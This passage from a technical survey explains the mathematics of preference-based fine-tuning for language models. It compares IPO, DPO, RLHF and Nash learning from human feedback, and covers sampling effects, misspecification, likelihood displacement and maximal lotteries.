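Each comparison therefore sets a target lead of 1/(2τ) for the winner's log-ratio over the loser's. When raters disagree, these targets average out, so if a share p of raters prefers i to j, the average target for i's lead over j is (p − ½)/τ. At τ = 0.1, the five raters' average targets are a lead of −1 for A over B, 5 for A over C, and 1 for B over C. No policy can meet all three, because the first and third together imply that A and C have equal log-ratios. The least-squares solution gives A a lead of 0.67 over B and 3.33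 over C, which equal the differences in Borda scores divided by τ.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the sampling distribution and the reference policy cover the same answers. If raters never see an answer that the reference policy can give, the loss doesn't determine that answer's probability.

Bradley-Terry scores also follow the Borda ranking when the compared answers are independent draws, so IPO, RLHF and DPO must rank the answers in the same order if the reference policy is uniform. They can differ only in how strongly they favour the top answers. This casts doubt on one comparison in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' paper, a small experiment with four answers. The fourth answer beat each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beat the second 99% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO favoured the first. Gheshlaghi Azar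 and colleagues attribute this difference to the 99% result, but with exact preferences and independent draws, the two targets must have the same top answer. The difference more likely came from the sample of comparisons or from incomplete training.

### Why the same τ means different things

At τ = 0.1, the RLHF target gives A a probability of 95%, and the IPO target gives it 65%. Most of this difference comes from the units, because τ weighs divergence against reward in RLHF and against win rate in IPO. The gap is therefore weak evidence that IPO is the more cautious method.

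Gaps between win rates can't exceed 1, so at τ = 1 IPO can multiply the reference policy's odds between two answers by at most e, about 2.7. RLHF has no such limit, because gaps between Bradley-Terry scores can be arbitrarily large. IPO's target for the five raters at τ = 1 is 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27, much closer to uniform than RLHF's target at the same τ. At τ = 0.46, RLHF's target is 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02, which to two decimal places is the same as IPO's target at τ = 0.1.

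The conversion factor of 4.6 is specific to that example. With two answers sampled equally often, a 60–40 preference gives a score gap of 0.41 and a win-rate gap of 0.1, so the factor is about 4. A 99–1 preference gives gaps of 4.6 and 0.49, so the factor is above 9. If the preference is unanimous, the score gap is infinite, and no value of τ keeps RLHF's target near the reference policy. IPO's target would still give the losing answer 38% of the time at τ = 1 and about 0.7% at τ = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues see this as IPO's main advantage. A fair experiment would still compare the two methods at the same divergence from the reference policy, because the same τ can produce different divergences.

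*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss on a comparison may still give the losing answer more often if the reference policy strongly favoured it. This can happen because the gap is bounded. Zero loss means that the odds in favour of the winner have grown by a factor of exp[1/(2τ)], which is 1.6 at τ = 1 and 148 at τ = 0.1. Neither increase would make the 200-word answer more likely than its rival, because it started out 28,000 times less likely.

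### How sampling changes the IPO target

IPO avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption, but its target still depends on which opponents the answers face. The five-rater example at τ = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, gives:

| Sampling distribution (A, B, C) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.16 |

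Only the last two distributions put B, the Condorcet winner, on top. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no sampling distribution works for every set of preferences. For any distribution that samples every answer, they construct preferences among three answers for which IPO ranks another answer above the Condorcet winner. In the example for uniform sampling, answer 1 beats each of the others 58% of the time, but answer 2 beats answer 3 92% of the time, so answer 2 has an average win rate of 0.61, compared with 0.56 for answer 1.

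Chen and colleagues prove that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, a developer who can choose the distribution of opponents to suit the preferences can make IPO rank that winner first. If every opponent is the Condorcet winner itself, the winner ties with itself and scores 0.5, while every other answer loses to it more than half the time and scores less. The winner still ranks first if a small share of the opponents are other answers.

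Suppose the winner beats every other answer with probability at least ½ + m. Compared with a given rival, its win rate is at least m higher when the opponent is the winner itself or that rival, and at most ½ − m lower when the opponent is a third answer. The winner is therefore guaranteed to stay ahead of the rival if third answers make up less than 2m of the sample. For B, which wins 60–40, the limit is 20%, as in the earlier example. For a winner with only 51% support, it is 2%.

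This is hard to use in practice. The developer has to know which answer is the Condorcet winner before choosing the sample, and a language model rarely gives the same long answer often enough for it to make up most of the sample. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences from earlier comparisons but leave the method to future work. Sampling mostly the winner also hides differences among the other answers. In the table's last row, C's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.16 because A and C do equally well against B. All five raters prefer A to C, but few of the comparisons are between those two answers.

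When there is no Condorcet winner, Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. Some sampling distribution makes IPO rank the whole group above the rest. But they also show that some preferences have a clear majority ranking from best to worst that IPO cannot reproduce under any distribution that samples all the answers.

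These reversals can't happen if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they do under the Bradley-Terry model. IPO then keeps the answers in the right order however they are sampled, but the sampling still changes how strongly its target favours better answers. Suppose two good answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 0, so that 73% of raters prefer the first. Against a terrible answer with a score of −5, both win more than 99% of the time, and their win rates differ by only 0.004. Against either good answer, their win rates differ by 0.23. At τ = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, IPO's target gives the two answers almost equal probability if nearly all the opponents are terrible, but makes the first ten times as likely as the second if nearly all are good. RLHF's target would be the same in both cases, because the Bradley-Terry scores don't change.

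Chen and colleagues prove that this sharpening occurs more generally when there are a few good answers and many poor ones. As a model improves, it samples fewer of the poor answers, so a new round of IPO can produce a less varied model even with the same raters, reference policy and τ. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that if the developer keeps drawing both answers from the current model throughout training, IPO's target changes to the regularized Nash equilibrium of the preference game.

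## Where DPO ends up when its assumptions fail

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy only if the model can represent that policy, the comparisons cover every answer the reference policy can give, and a finite set of best-fitting scores exists. Real training often violates all three conditions, and DPO can then lower the probability of the answers that raters preferred.

### When the model can't express the target

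The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give any probability to any answer. A real language model has far fewer weights than possible answers, so a change that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies where DPO ends up under this restriction, assuming unlimited comparisons and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

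A policy π gives each answer y an implied score, τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so with m possible answers its scores form a point in m-dimensional space. A model with d weights can only reach points on a surface of at most d dimensions, and the true scores usually lie off it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the point on this surface whose implied preferences have the lowest KL divergence from the true ones, weighted by how often raters compared each pair. The Bradley-Terry optimum comes from the same projection, but here the limits of the model prevent an exact fit.

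Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, which we can call best, middling and worst. The reference policy gives each a third of the time. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^−θ for the best answer, e^θ for the middling one and 1 for the worst. It therefore can't favour the middling answer over the worst without also making the best answer less likely. At τ = 1, the outcomes are:

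| Policy | Best | Middling | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons middling against worst | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |

In the last row, DPO has minimized its loss perfectly but reversed the order of the top two answers and pushed the average reward below its starting value. The labels are accurate and the reference policy covers every answer, so good coverage isn't enough to prevent this. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't end up below its starting reward, because it can always stay at the reference policy. The comparison somewhat favors RLHF because it restricts the policy but not the reward model.

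Gopalan and colleagues propose fixing this with AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to each training answer's score. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the model can't express, and a penalty keeps them from accounting for what the model could learn. In the example, the best and middling answers must share one number. The fit then gives the best answer a 51% probability however unevenly the comparisons are spread across pairs, as long as they link all three answers. This is below RLHF's 66% because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large τ.

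They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large gain may not come from correcting the geometry. The extra numbers also let the model fit individual labels without changing its policy as much, which could reduce overfitting.

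### When the reference model favours the losing answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires RLHF's target to give the preferred answer more often than the rejected one. This fails if the reference policy's log-odds favour the rejected answer by at least the reward gap divided by τ.

Suppose 73% of raters prefer the first of two answers, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, but the reference policy gives the second answer ten times as often. At τ = 1, RLHF's target raises the first answer's probability from 9% to only 21%. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in this case. But with exact preferences, DPO's loss is also lowest at 21%. They prove a difference by treating the preferred answer as the winner of every comparison. DPO then has no finite optimum even when their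 assumption holds, so the assumption doesn't explain the difference between the two methods.

Their practical warning still holds, because the DPO loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. Progress also slows during training. If Δ is the growth in the winner's log-odds since the start of training, the comparison's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(−τΔ), which starts at 0.5. At τ = 0.1, it drops to 0.27 by the time the policy has closed a log-odds gap of 10, and to 0.009 for a gap of 47.

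Gaps of that size are common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct at τ = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward gap divided by τ averaged only 0.20. Their assumption failed for 45.5% of pairs. This is less serious than it sounds, because a model can give an excellent long answer a lower probability than a poor short one and still usually write good answers.

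Their repair, constrained preference optimization (CPO), replaces τΔ in the DPO loss with τΔ − m, where

m = γ[1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)]

and γ is a setting that the developer chooses. The policy then has to raise the winner's odds further to reach the same loss. This deliberately gives up the equivalence with ordinary RLHF. Taken literally, the margin is also astronomically large for long answers, whose probabilities are tiny, so the loss would keep pushing at nearly full strength.

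On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with a baseline's, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6% and DPO 25.1%. Yang and colleagues then made the reference model worse by training it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the dataset. When training started from these worse models, DPO scored between 15% and 17% and CPO between 24% and 28%, though with a different judge. CPO's advantage is therefore much clearer when the reference model is bad.

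### When no scores can reproduce the preferences

A larger model can come closer to the best-fitting scores, but it can't make preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the remaining error with *triangle-curl*. For any three answers i, j and k, the log-odds that i beats j, j beats k and k beats i sum to zero exactly when the answers satisfy the product rule for an exact Bradley-Terry fit. Triangle-curl, I, is the average of this sum squared, over three answers drawn independently from the sampling distribution.

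Let E be the gap between the lowest loss that DPO can reach with unlimited capacity and the loss of a predictor that can fit every pair separately. Wills and colleagues prove that E is at most I/24, and that it is at least δ²I/6 if all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. A real network also has error from limited capacity and finite data. Developers can reduce both, but the error from triangle-curl remains.

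The five raters from the running example fall outside this theorem because their unanimous preference for A over C has infinite log-odds. Suppose instead that 90% of raters prefer A to C, with the other preferences unchanged. Under uniform sampling, I is about 1.07, so E must lie between 0.002 and 0.045, and its actual value is 0.032. Even with unlimited data and capacity, DPO would predict that 54% of raters prefer A to B, but only 40% do.

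Wills and colleagues also use the loss to bound the policy's shortfall in *contextual preference accuracy*, which is how often training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the other answer's. Accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In this example the bound is 25 percentage points, and the actual shortfall is 4.4. They point out that high accuracy doesn't establish that the model writes better answers, because training can make both answers less likely while still raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

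### When one answer wins every comparison

Suppose the data contain a single comparison. The DPO loss is

log(1 + e^(−τΔ)),

where Δ is again the growth in the winner's log-odds. The loss falls whenever Δ grows, and it approaches zero without ever reaching it. There is no finite minimizer, and in the limit the losing answer has zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens for every τ, so the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves. If gradient descent acts directly on Δ, then Δ eventually grows roughly in proportion to log(t)/τ after t steps. A larger τ slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

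A small dataset can make preferences look unanimous even when raters disagree. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, a single label is always unanimous, and three labels all favour that answer about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO on three answers with one label for each pair, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave almost all the probability to the top answer at every τ they tested. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large, because its target for Δ is finite.

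A reward model that could give each answer any score would have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite so that the KL penalty can balance them. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this protection. Developers can stop DPO training early, but the policy they release then depends on when they stopped.

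### When probability moves to answers outside the data

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities, so it doesn't determine how much probability the two answers have together. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) gives a severe example, in which each answer in the dataset appears in only one pair and has its own adjustable parameter. In this case, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the losing answers' total probability approaches zero and every winner keeps some probability, however small.

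For example, suppose the reference policy assigns 30% probability to the winner, 30% to the loser and 40% to an answer outside the data. The table compares two possible policies at τ = 1.

| Policy | Winner | Loser | Answer outside the data | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.18 |
| Degenerate | 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 99.9% | 0.000001 |

The second policy has a far lower loss, though it almost never gives the winning answer. It nearly always gives an answer that nobody has compared with any other, and that answer could be excellent or dangerous.

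If raters labeled the same pair more times and sometimes disagreed, the ratio would have a finite target, but the third answer's probability would still be undetermined. RLHF does determine this probability, because its objective applies to every answer the policy can give. However, it relies on the reward model's estimate for an answer that raters never saw, and that estimate may be wrong.

Fisch and colleagues recommend training a reward model first and then fitting the policy to it by *reward distillation*. For each pair, training minimizes the squared difference between τΔ and the gap in reward, so a finite reward gap gives Δ a finite target. The reward model can also score pairs that no human has labelled, which lets a developer cover many more answers without collecting more labels. They prove that, with sufficiently diverse pairs, distillation has the same optimum as RLHF. Kim and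 colleagues note that it keeps much of DPO's simplicity because it doesn't need the gradient estimates used in reinforcement learning.

The policy also inherits the reward model's mistakes. To limit them, Fisch and colleagues propose a pessimistic version that maximizes the worst-case improvement across several plausible reward models. They report that distillation, especially the pessimistic version, performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data.

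### Why preferred answers become less likely

The probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers often fall during DPO training, which researchers call *likelihood displacement*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that this also happens on test data.

Some decline in the preferred answers' probability is unavoidable. Developers often train the model to imitate these answers before DPO, which makes them roughly typical of the reference policy. Averaged over answers drawn from the reference policy, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of such answers. *From r to Q* (2024) makes a similar argument. In its summarization experiment, preferred and rejected answers both became less likely when imitation training came first. Without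 it, the preferred answers stayed more likely than under the reference policy.

When the preferred answer loses probability, the danger depends on which answers gain it. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-word answers. The preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every setting. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. IPO produced similar results, so a finite target for the ratio doesn't solve the problem.

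A gradient step on a single comparison can make the preferred answer less likely, which could not happen if each answer had its own parameter. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying that word's vector by a context vector that all the words share. Suppose these vectors have only one dimension, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the context vector in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = 1. A small step s lowers the score of "No" by s and the score of "Never" by 2s but raises the score of "Yes" by 2s, so "No" can lose probability to "Yes" even as it gains on "Never".

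In real models, vectors have thousands of dimensions and training also changes the word vectors, but Razin and colleagues prove that a similar effect remains. The more the preferred and rejected words' vectors align, the more training lowers the preferred word's probability.

Displacement can also come from disagreement among raters. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a small DPO step makes an answer more likely if it wins more often than the current model predicts, and less likely if it wins less often. An answer that wins 60% of its comparisons therefore becomes less likely if the model predicts 70%.

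For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the context vectors across the winning and losing answers, the score is

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports an experiment that trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, which measure how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the two answers are. The preferred answers lost the most probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict these changes.

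Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models, both small by current standards, to refuse unsafe requests. The training data were pairs of answers the models had written themselves. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, with one labeled better than the other. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

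Adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred answers prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one answer that complied, so a developer who wants more refusals should collect such pairs.

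## The Nash equilibrium of a preference game

RLHF, DPO and IPO all give each answer a single score and favour answers with high scores. The score depends on which other answers appeared in the comparisons, so a model can answer A even when a majority of its five raters prefer B. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which removes the dependence on a fixed set of alternatives. It aims for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy.

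### The game and its guarantee

Suppose two policies, π and π′, answer the same prompt, and a randomly drawn rater picks the better answer. The probability that π wins is

P(π beats π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y beats y′), summed over every pair of answers.

Each player's payoff is its probability of winning, so the two payoffs add up to 1. Munos and colleagues define the target, π\*, as the policy with the highest worst-case win rate over all opponents.

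No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because an opponent that copies it wins half the time. If the opponent had to commit to a policy first, the player could secure 50% by copying it. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the order of commitment does not matter in games like this one, as long as both players may randomize. Some policy π\* therefore secures at least 50% against every opponent, even when the player commits first. When both players choose π\*, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

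If the policy can answer each prompt freely, the guarantee holds on every prompt and not just on average. If it failed on some prompts, an opponent could beat π\* on average by doing better on those prompts and copying π\* on the rest.

The guarantee sets only a minimum win rate, so another policy may do better against a particular opponent. In the five-rater example, always answering B wins at least half of comparisons against any policy. Against a policy that always answers C, it wins only 60%, while always answering A would win every comparison. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the answers are good. If every available answer is harmful, the equilibrium consists of the harmful answers that raters mind least.

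Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a win rate can also hide rare but dangerous answers. Suppose one policy always gives an answer that wins 60% of comparisons. Another gives an answer that wins two thirds of comparisons nine times in ten, and a dangerous answer that always loses one time in ten. Both win 60% overall, so they get the same payoff. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with risk measures from finance that give bad outcomes more weight. They prove that the game, with a KL penalty, still has a unique equilibrium. In their experiments, using these risk measures raised win rates on safety without a statistically significant drop in the overall win rate.

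Win rates between whole models can form cycles even when raters agree about every answer. Munos and colleagues show this with an example adapted from a dice puzzle. The possible answers are the numbers 1 to 9, and every rater prefers the higher number. Each of three models picks at random, with equal probability, from its own set of answers. The first picks from 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A developer comparing only these models would find no best one, although the equilibrium over all policies is to always answer 9.

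### An old voting rule

The equilibrium policy is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Germain Kreweras, who introduced it in the 1960s as a voting rule that selects a lottery over candidates, and to Peter Fishburn, who developed the theory in 1984. Voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*. They define the majority margin between two candidates as

M(i, j) = P(i beats j) − P(j beats i)

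and look for a lottery whose expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. A margin of zero is a win rate of 50%, so this is the same condition as before.

Machine learning researchers reached the same idea through *dueling bandits*, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. Sometimes no option beats all the others, so in 2015 Miroslav Dudík and colleagues proposed aiming instead for the *von Neumann winner*, a random mix of options that wins at least half its duels against any option.

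Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that NLHF's equilibrium is the maximal lottery. Their proof allows raters to be indifferent between two answers, provided they then choose at random. Raters who tend to pick the first answer would violate this condition, so a developer should randomize the order of the answers.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to choose maximal lotteries over other rules. In 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. They cite a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that, if the outcome may be random, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of these conditions.

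### Condorcet winners, cycles and the Smith set

If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. Suppose B is the Condorcet winner and a policy sometimes gives another answer. An opponent that always answers B ties when the policy also answers B and wins more than half the time when the policy answers anything else. The policy therefore loses to this opponent, so always answering B is the only policy that no opponent can beat.

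Cycles work like rock-paper-scissors. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If a policy gives these answers with probabilities a, b and c, an opponent that always answers A wins with probability ½ + (b − c)/6. Keeping this at or below ½ requires b ≤ c. Similarly, the same limit requires c ≤ a against an opponent that always answers B, and a ≤ b against one that always answers C. All three probabilities must therefore be equal.

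The guarantee depends on this randomness. If a developer sets the model to always give its most likely answer, some opponent will win two thirds of the comparisons.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked these predictions by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons between colour names. With the five raters' preferences, the model nearly always answered A after RLHF and B after a self-play method that aims for the equilibrium. When C was removed, both methods produced B. On the three-way cycle, self-play gave each answer about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary answer. The experiment used one prompt and three one-word answers, so it tests the mathematics but provides little evidence about longer answers.

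If no two answers tie, a set of answers divides into tiers, where every answer in a higher tier beats every answer in a lower one. Each tier is either a single answer or a cycle. The top tier is the Smith set, which contains only the Condorcet winner if one exists.

The equilibrium never uses answers outside the Smith set. Suppose a policy gives some answers from inside the set and some from outside. An opponent that gives only the inside answers, in the same proportions, wins half the time against the policy's inside answers and more than half the time against its outside answers, so the policy loses overall. A policy with no inside answers loses to any member of the set. The equilibrium may give some members of the Smith set zero probability.

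Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates don't affect the maximal lottery. Adding copies of C to the five-rater example would widen A's lead in Borda score, but the equilibrium would still be to always answer B. Near-duplicates can change the lottery, however similar they are. If raters prefer a light rewording of B to the original 50.1% of the time, and the two do equally well against everything else, all of B's probability moves to the rewording. That is harmless if the rewording is as good as the original, but it shows the equilibrium can depend on tiny differences in preference.

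### Adding the KL penalty

In practice, each player also pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

If we hold the opponent fixed, the last term is a constant. The player then has the same problem as in RLHF, except that each answer's reward is its win rate against π′, which we can write as (Pπ′)(y). The best response is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) exp[(Pπ′)(y)/τ]. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

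π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp[(Pπ\*)(y)/τ] / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Because π\* appears on both sides, an algorithm has to solve for it. Economists call this a *quantal response equilibrium*, as Horwitz and colleagues note. It originally described players who choose better options more often, but not always.

Only one policy satisfies this equation. Suppose that π₁ and π₂ both do. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

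τ log[π₁(y)/π₂(y)] = (Pπ₁)(y) − (Pπ₂)(y) + a constant.

Now multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and sum over all answers. The left side becomes τ[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)]. The constant drops out, and the right side becomes

P(π₁ beats π₁) − P(π₁ beats π₂) − P(π₂ beats π₁) + P(π₂ beats π₂) = ½ − 1 + ½ = 0.

Both divergences must therefore be zero, so the two policies are the same. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation in a proof that also rules out equilibria in which the players choose different policies. Without the penalty, the game can have several equilibria when answers are tied.

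The penalty also weakens the guarantee. The regularized equilibrium wins at least half of comparisons against any policy whose KL divergence from the reference is no larger than its own, but a policy with a larger divergence may beat it.

Even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can lead to different policies. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose scores are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Suppose the policy has to give the first answer twice as often as the second, which strong regularization towards a reference policy could roughly enforce. Giving the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third then has the highest average reward, 0.73. Always giving the third answer averages only 0.69, but it wins 50.5% of comparisons against that policy. The second answer's high score raises the average reward more than the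 win rate, because an answer can't win more than 100% of its comparisons.

### Fixed and changing opponents

IPO's target has the same formula as the regularized equilibrium, except that the opponent is the fixed sampling distribution μ. Cai and colleagues describe IPO as a best response to a predefined opponent, with no guarantee against stronger ones. The table compares the two targets for the five raters, with a uniform reference policy and, for IPO, uniform sampling. Each cell lists the probabilities of A, B and C.

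| τ | Regularized equilibrium | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37, 0.36, 0.27 | 0.38, 0.35, 0.27 |
| 0.43 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.43, 0.37, 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.31, 0.64, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.33, 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

At τ = 0.1, the probabilities of A and B are nearly swapped between the two methods, although both use the same preferences, reference policy and τ. Against an opponent that gives the three answers equally often, IPO's policy wins 60% of comparisons and the equilibrium policy wins 57%. When the two policies are compared with each other, the equilibrium policy wins 52% of the time. A policy that always answers B would beat the equilibrium policy 54% of the time, but it is much further from the reference.

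At τ = 1, even the equilibrium slightly favours A. The strong penalty keeps both players' policies close to uniform, so the opponent answers C 27% of the time, and A's average win rate exceeds B's whenever that share is above one fifth. As τ falls, both players answer C less often, and B becomes more likely than A once τ drops below about 0.43. The regularized equilibrium therefore gives the Condorcet winner the highest probability only if the penalty is weak enough. If the reference policy strongly favoured A, the penalty would have to be weaker still.

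Munos and colleagues tested both kinds of opponent on text summarization. They trained one model against a fixed copy of its starting point and another against its current self. A larger language model then judged the summaries. In theory, the model trained against the fixed opponent should do best against that opponent. It won 94% of those comparisons, but the self-play model won 98%. The self-play model also won 79% of direct comparisons between the two trained models. One plausible reason is that a weak opponent stops being informative once nearly every summary beats it.

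### Which payoffs keep these properties

The players' payoff can be any function Ψ of the probability of winning, Ψ(P(y beats y′)). For unregularized games in which no two answers tie, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* exactly which functions preserve the equilibrium's main properties. The last two rows of the table also assume that Ψ is continuous at ½.

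| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner gets all the probability | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) when t > ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½ |
| The same, and the policy mixes answers when there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½ |
| All the probability stays in the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) when t < ½ |

The condition in the first row is weak because it depends only on which answer wins each majority vote. We can think of Ψ as the errors in a learned preference model. Even if the model gets every percentage wrong, the equilibrium still selects the Condorcet winner if each prediction is on the correct side of 50%.

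The log-odds, log[t/(1 − t)], satisfy all three conditions and are the payoff that connects ΨPO to RLHF. They stay finite in the earlier variant where 90% of raters prefer A to C. In that variant, A has average log-odds of 0.60 against a fixed uniform opponent and B has 0.27, so A comes first. When the opponent can adapt, the equilibrium puts all the probability on B. The payoff is the same in both cases, so the majority's choice wins because the opponent adapts.

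Staying in the Smith set is more demanding, because the probabilities a preference model gives for response A beating response B and for B beating A must add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models used in practice don't guarantee this.

Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each majority is 60–40, and a fourth answer loses to all of them by 51 to 49. A flawed model might predict a 60% win rate for each winner in the cycle but 30% instead of 40% for each loser, and 48% for the fourth answer against each of the others. If the opponent plays the three cycle answers equally often, each of them has a predicted win rate of 47%, while the fourth answer has 48%. In one equilibrium of this game, the first player therefore always gives the fourth answer, even though it loses every majority vote. A developer can avoid this by running the model on each pair of answers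 in both orders and averaging the results.

### Does the equilibrium respect diversity?

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, three equally large groups each care about only one pair of answers. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. These preferences form a cycle, so the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time.

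If the first group shrinks to 32% of raters and the others grow to 34% each, the equilibrium moves to 34%, 34% and 32% for answers 1, 2 and 3. RLHF without a KL penalty would always give answer 1, but if the first group had grown slightly instead, it would always give answer 2. The equilibrium's stability is an advantage here, since small changes in who the raters are shouldn't reverse a model's behaviour.

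But the probabilities don't follow the groups' preferences. When the group that prefers answer 2 to answer 1 shrank, answer 3 became less likely, even though that group is indifferent about answer 3. This is because, in any three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the *other* two.

Suppose two raters rank the answers A, B, C, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. A beats B by 80 to 20, while B beats C and C beats A by 60 to 40. The equilibrium policy gives C 60% of the time, and A and B 20% each. C is three times as likely as A, even though each is the first choice of two raters and A has the highest Borda score under uniform sampling. Because A beats B by a large margin, an opponent can do well by playing A, so the policy must give C often to counter it.

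Mixing also requires a cycle in the majority preferences, and raters can disagree without creating one. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium always gives that answer, even though 49% prefer the other. In the original five-rater example, the equilibrium always gives B, even though two raters rank it last. If a large number of raters each rank three answers at random, there is a Condorcet winner about 91% of the time, so the equilibrium would usually be a single answer even with that much disagreement.

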